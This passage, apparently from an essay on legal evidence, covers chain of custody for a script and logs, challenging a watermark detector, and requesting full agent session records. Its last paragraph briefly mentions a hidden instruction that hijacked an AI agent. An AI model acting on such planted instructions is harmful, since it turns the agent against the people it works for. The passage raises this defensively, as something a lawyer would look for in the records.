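The court would also want a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who held the evidence and what they did with it. For the script, the record would include its hash, who copied it from the server and when, who sent it to the provider, and which version of the detector the provider ran. For a log, it would also include who could change the entries and whether anyone outside the organisation held a copy or a hash of the log. Like a hash chain, this record doesn't help if an entry was false from the start.

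The defence also needs a fair chance to challenge the evidence. This is difficult with a watermark if the provider keeps the key secret, especially if the provider might be sued itself and would benefit from a finding that a customer was to blame. A judge could let the defence's expert examine the detector under a confidentiality order. Alternatively, the expert could send the provider several hundred unlabelled scripts whose origins the expert knows, then count the detector's mistakes. This would keep the key secret and expose a badly flawed detector, but it couldn't confirm a very low false-positive rate.

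If the prosecution presents a log, the studio's lawyer should ask for the whole session and the account's other activity that day, not just the commands that reached the firm. The omitted records could include a hidden instruction that hijacked the agent or the first request from a thief's server.
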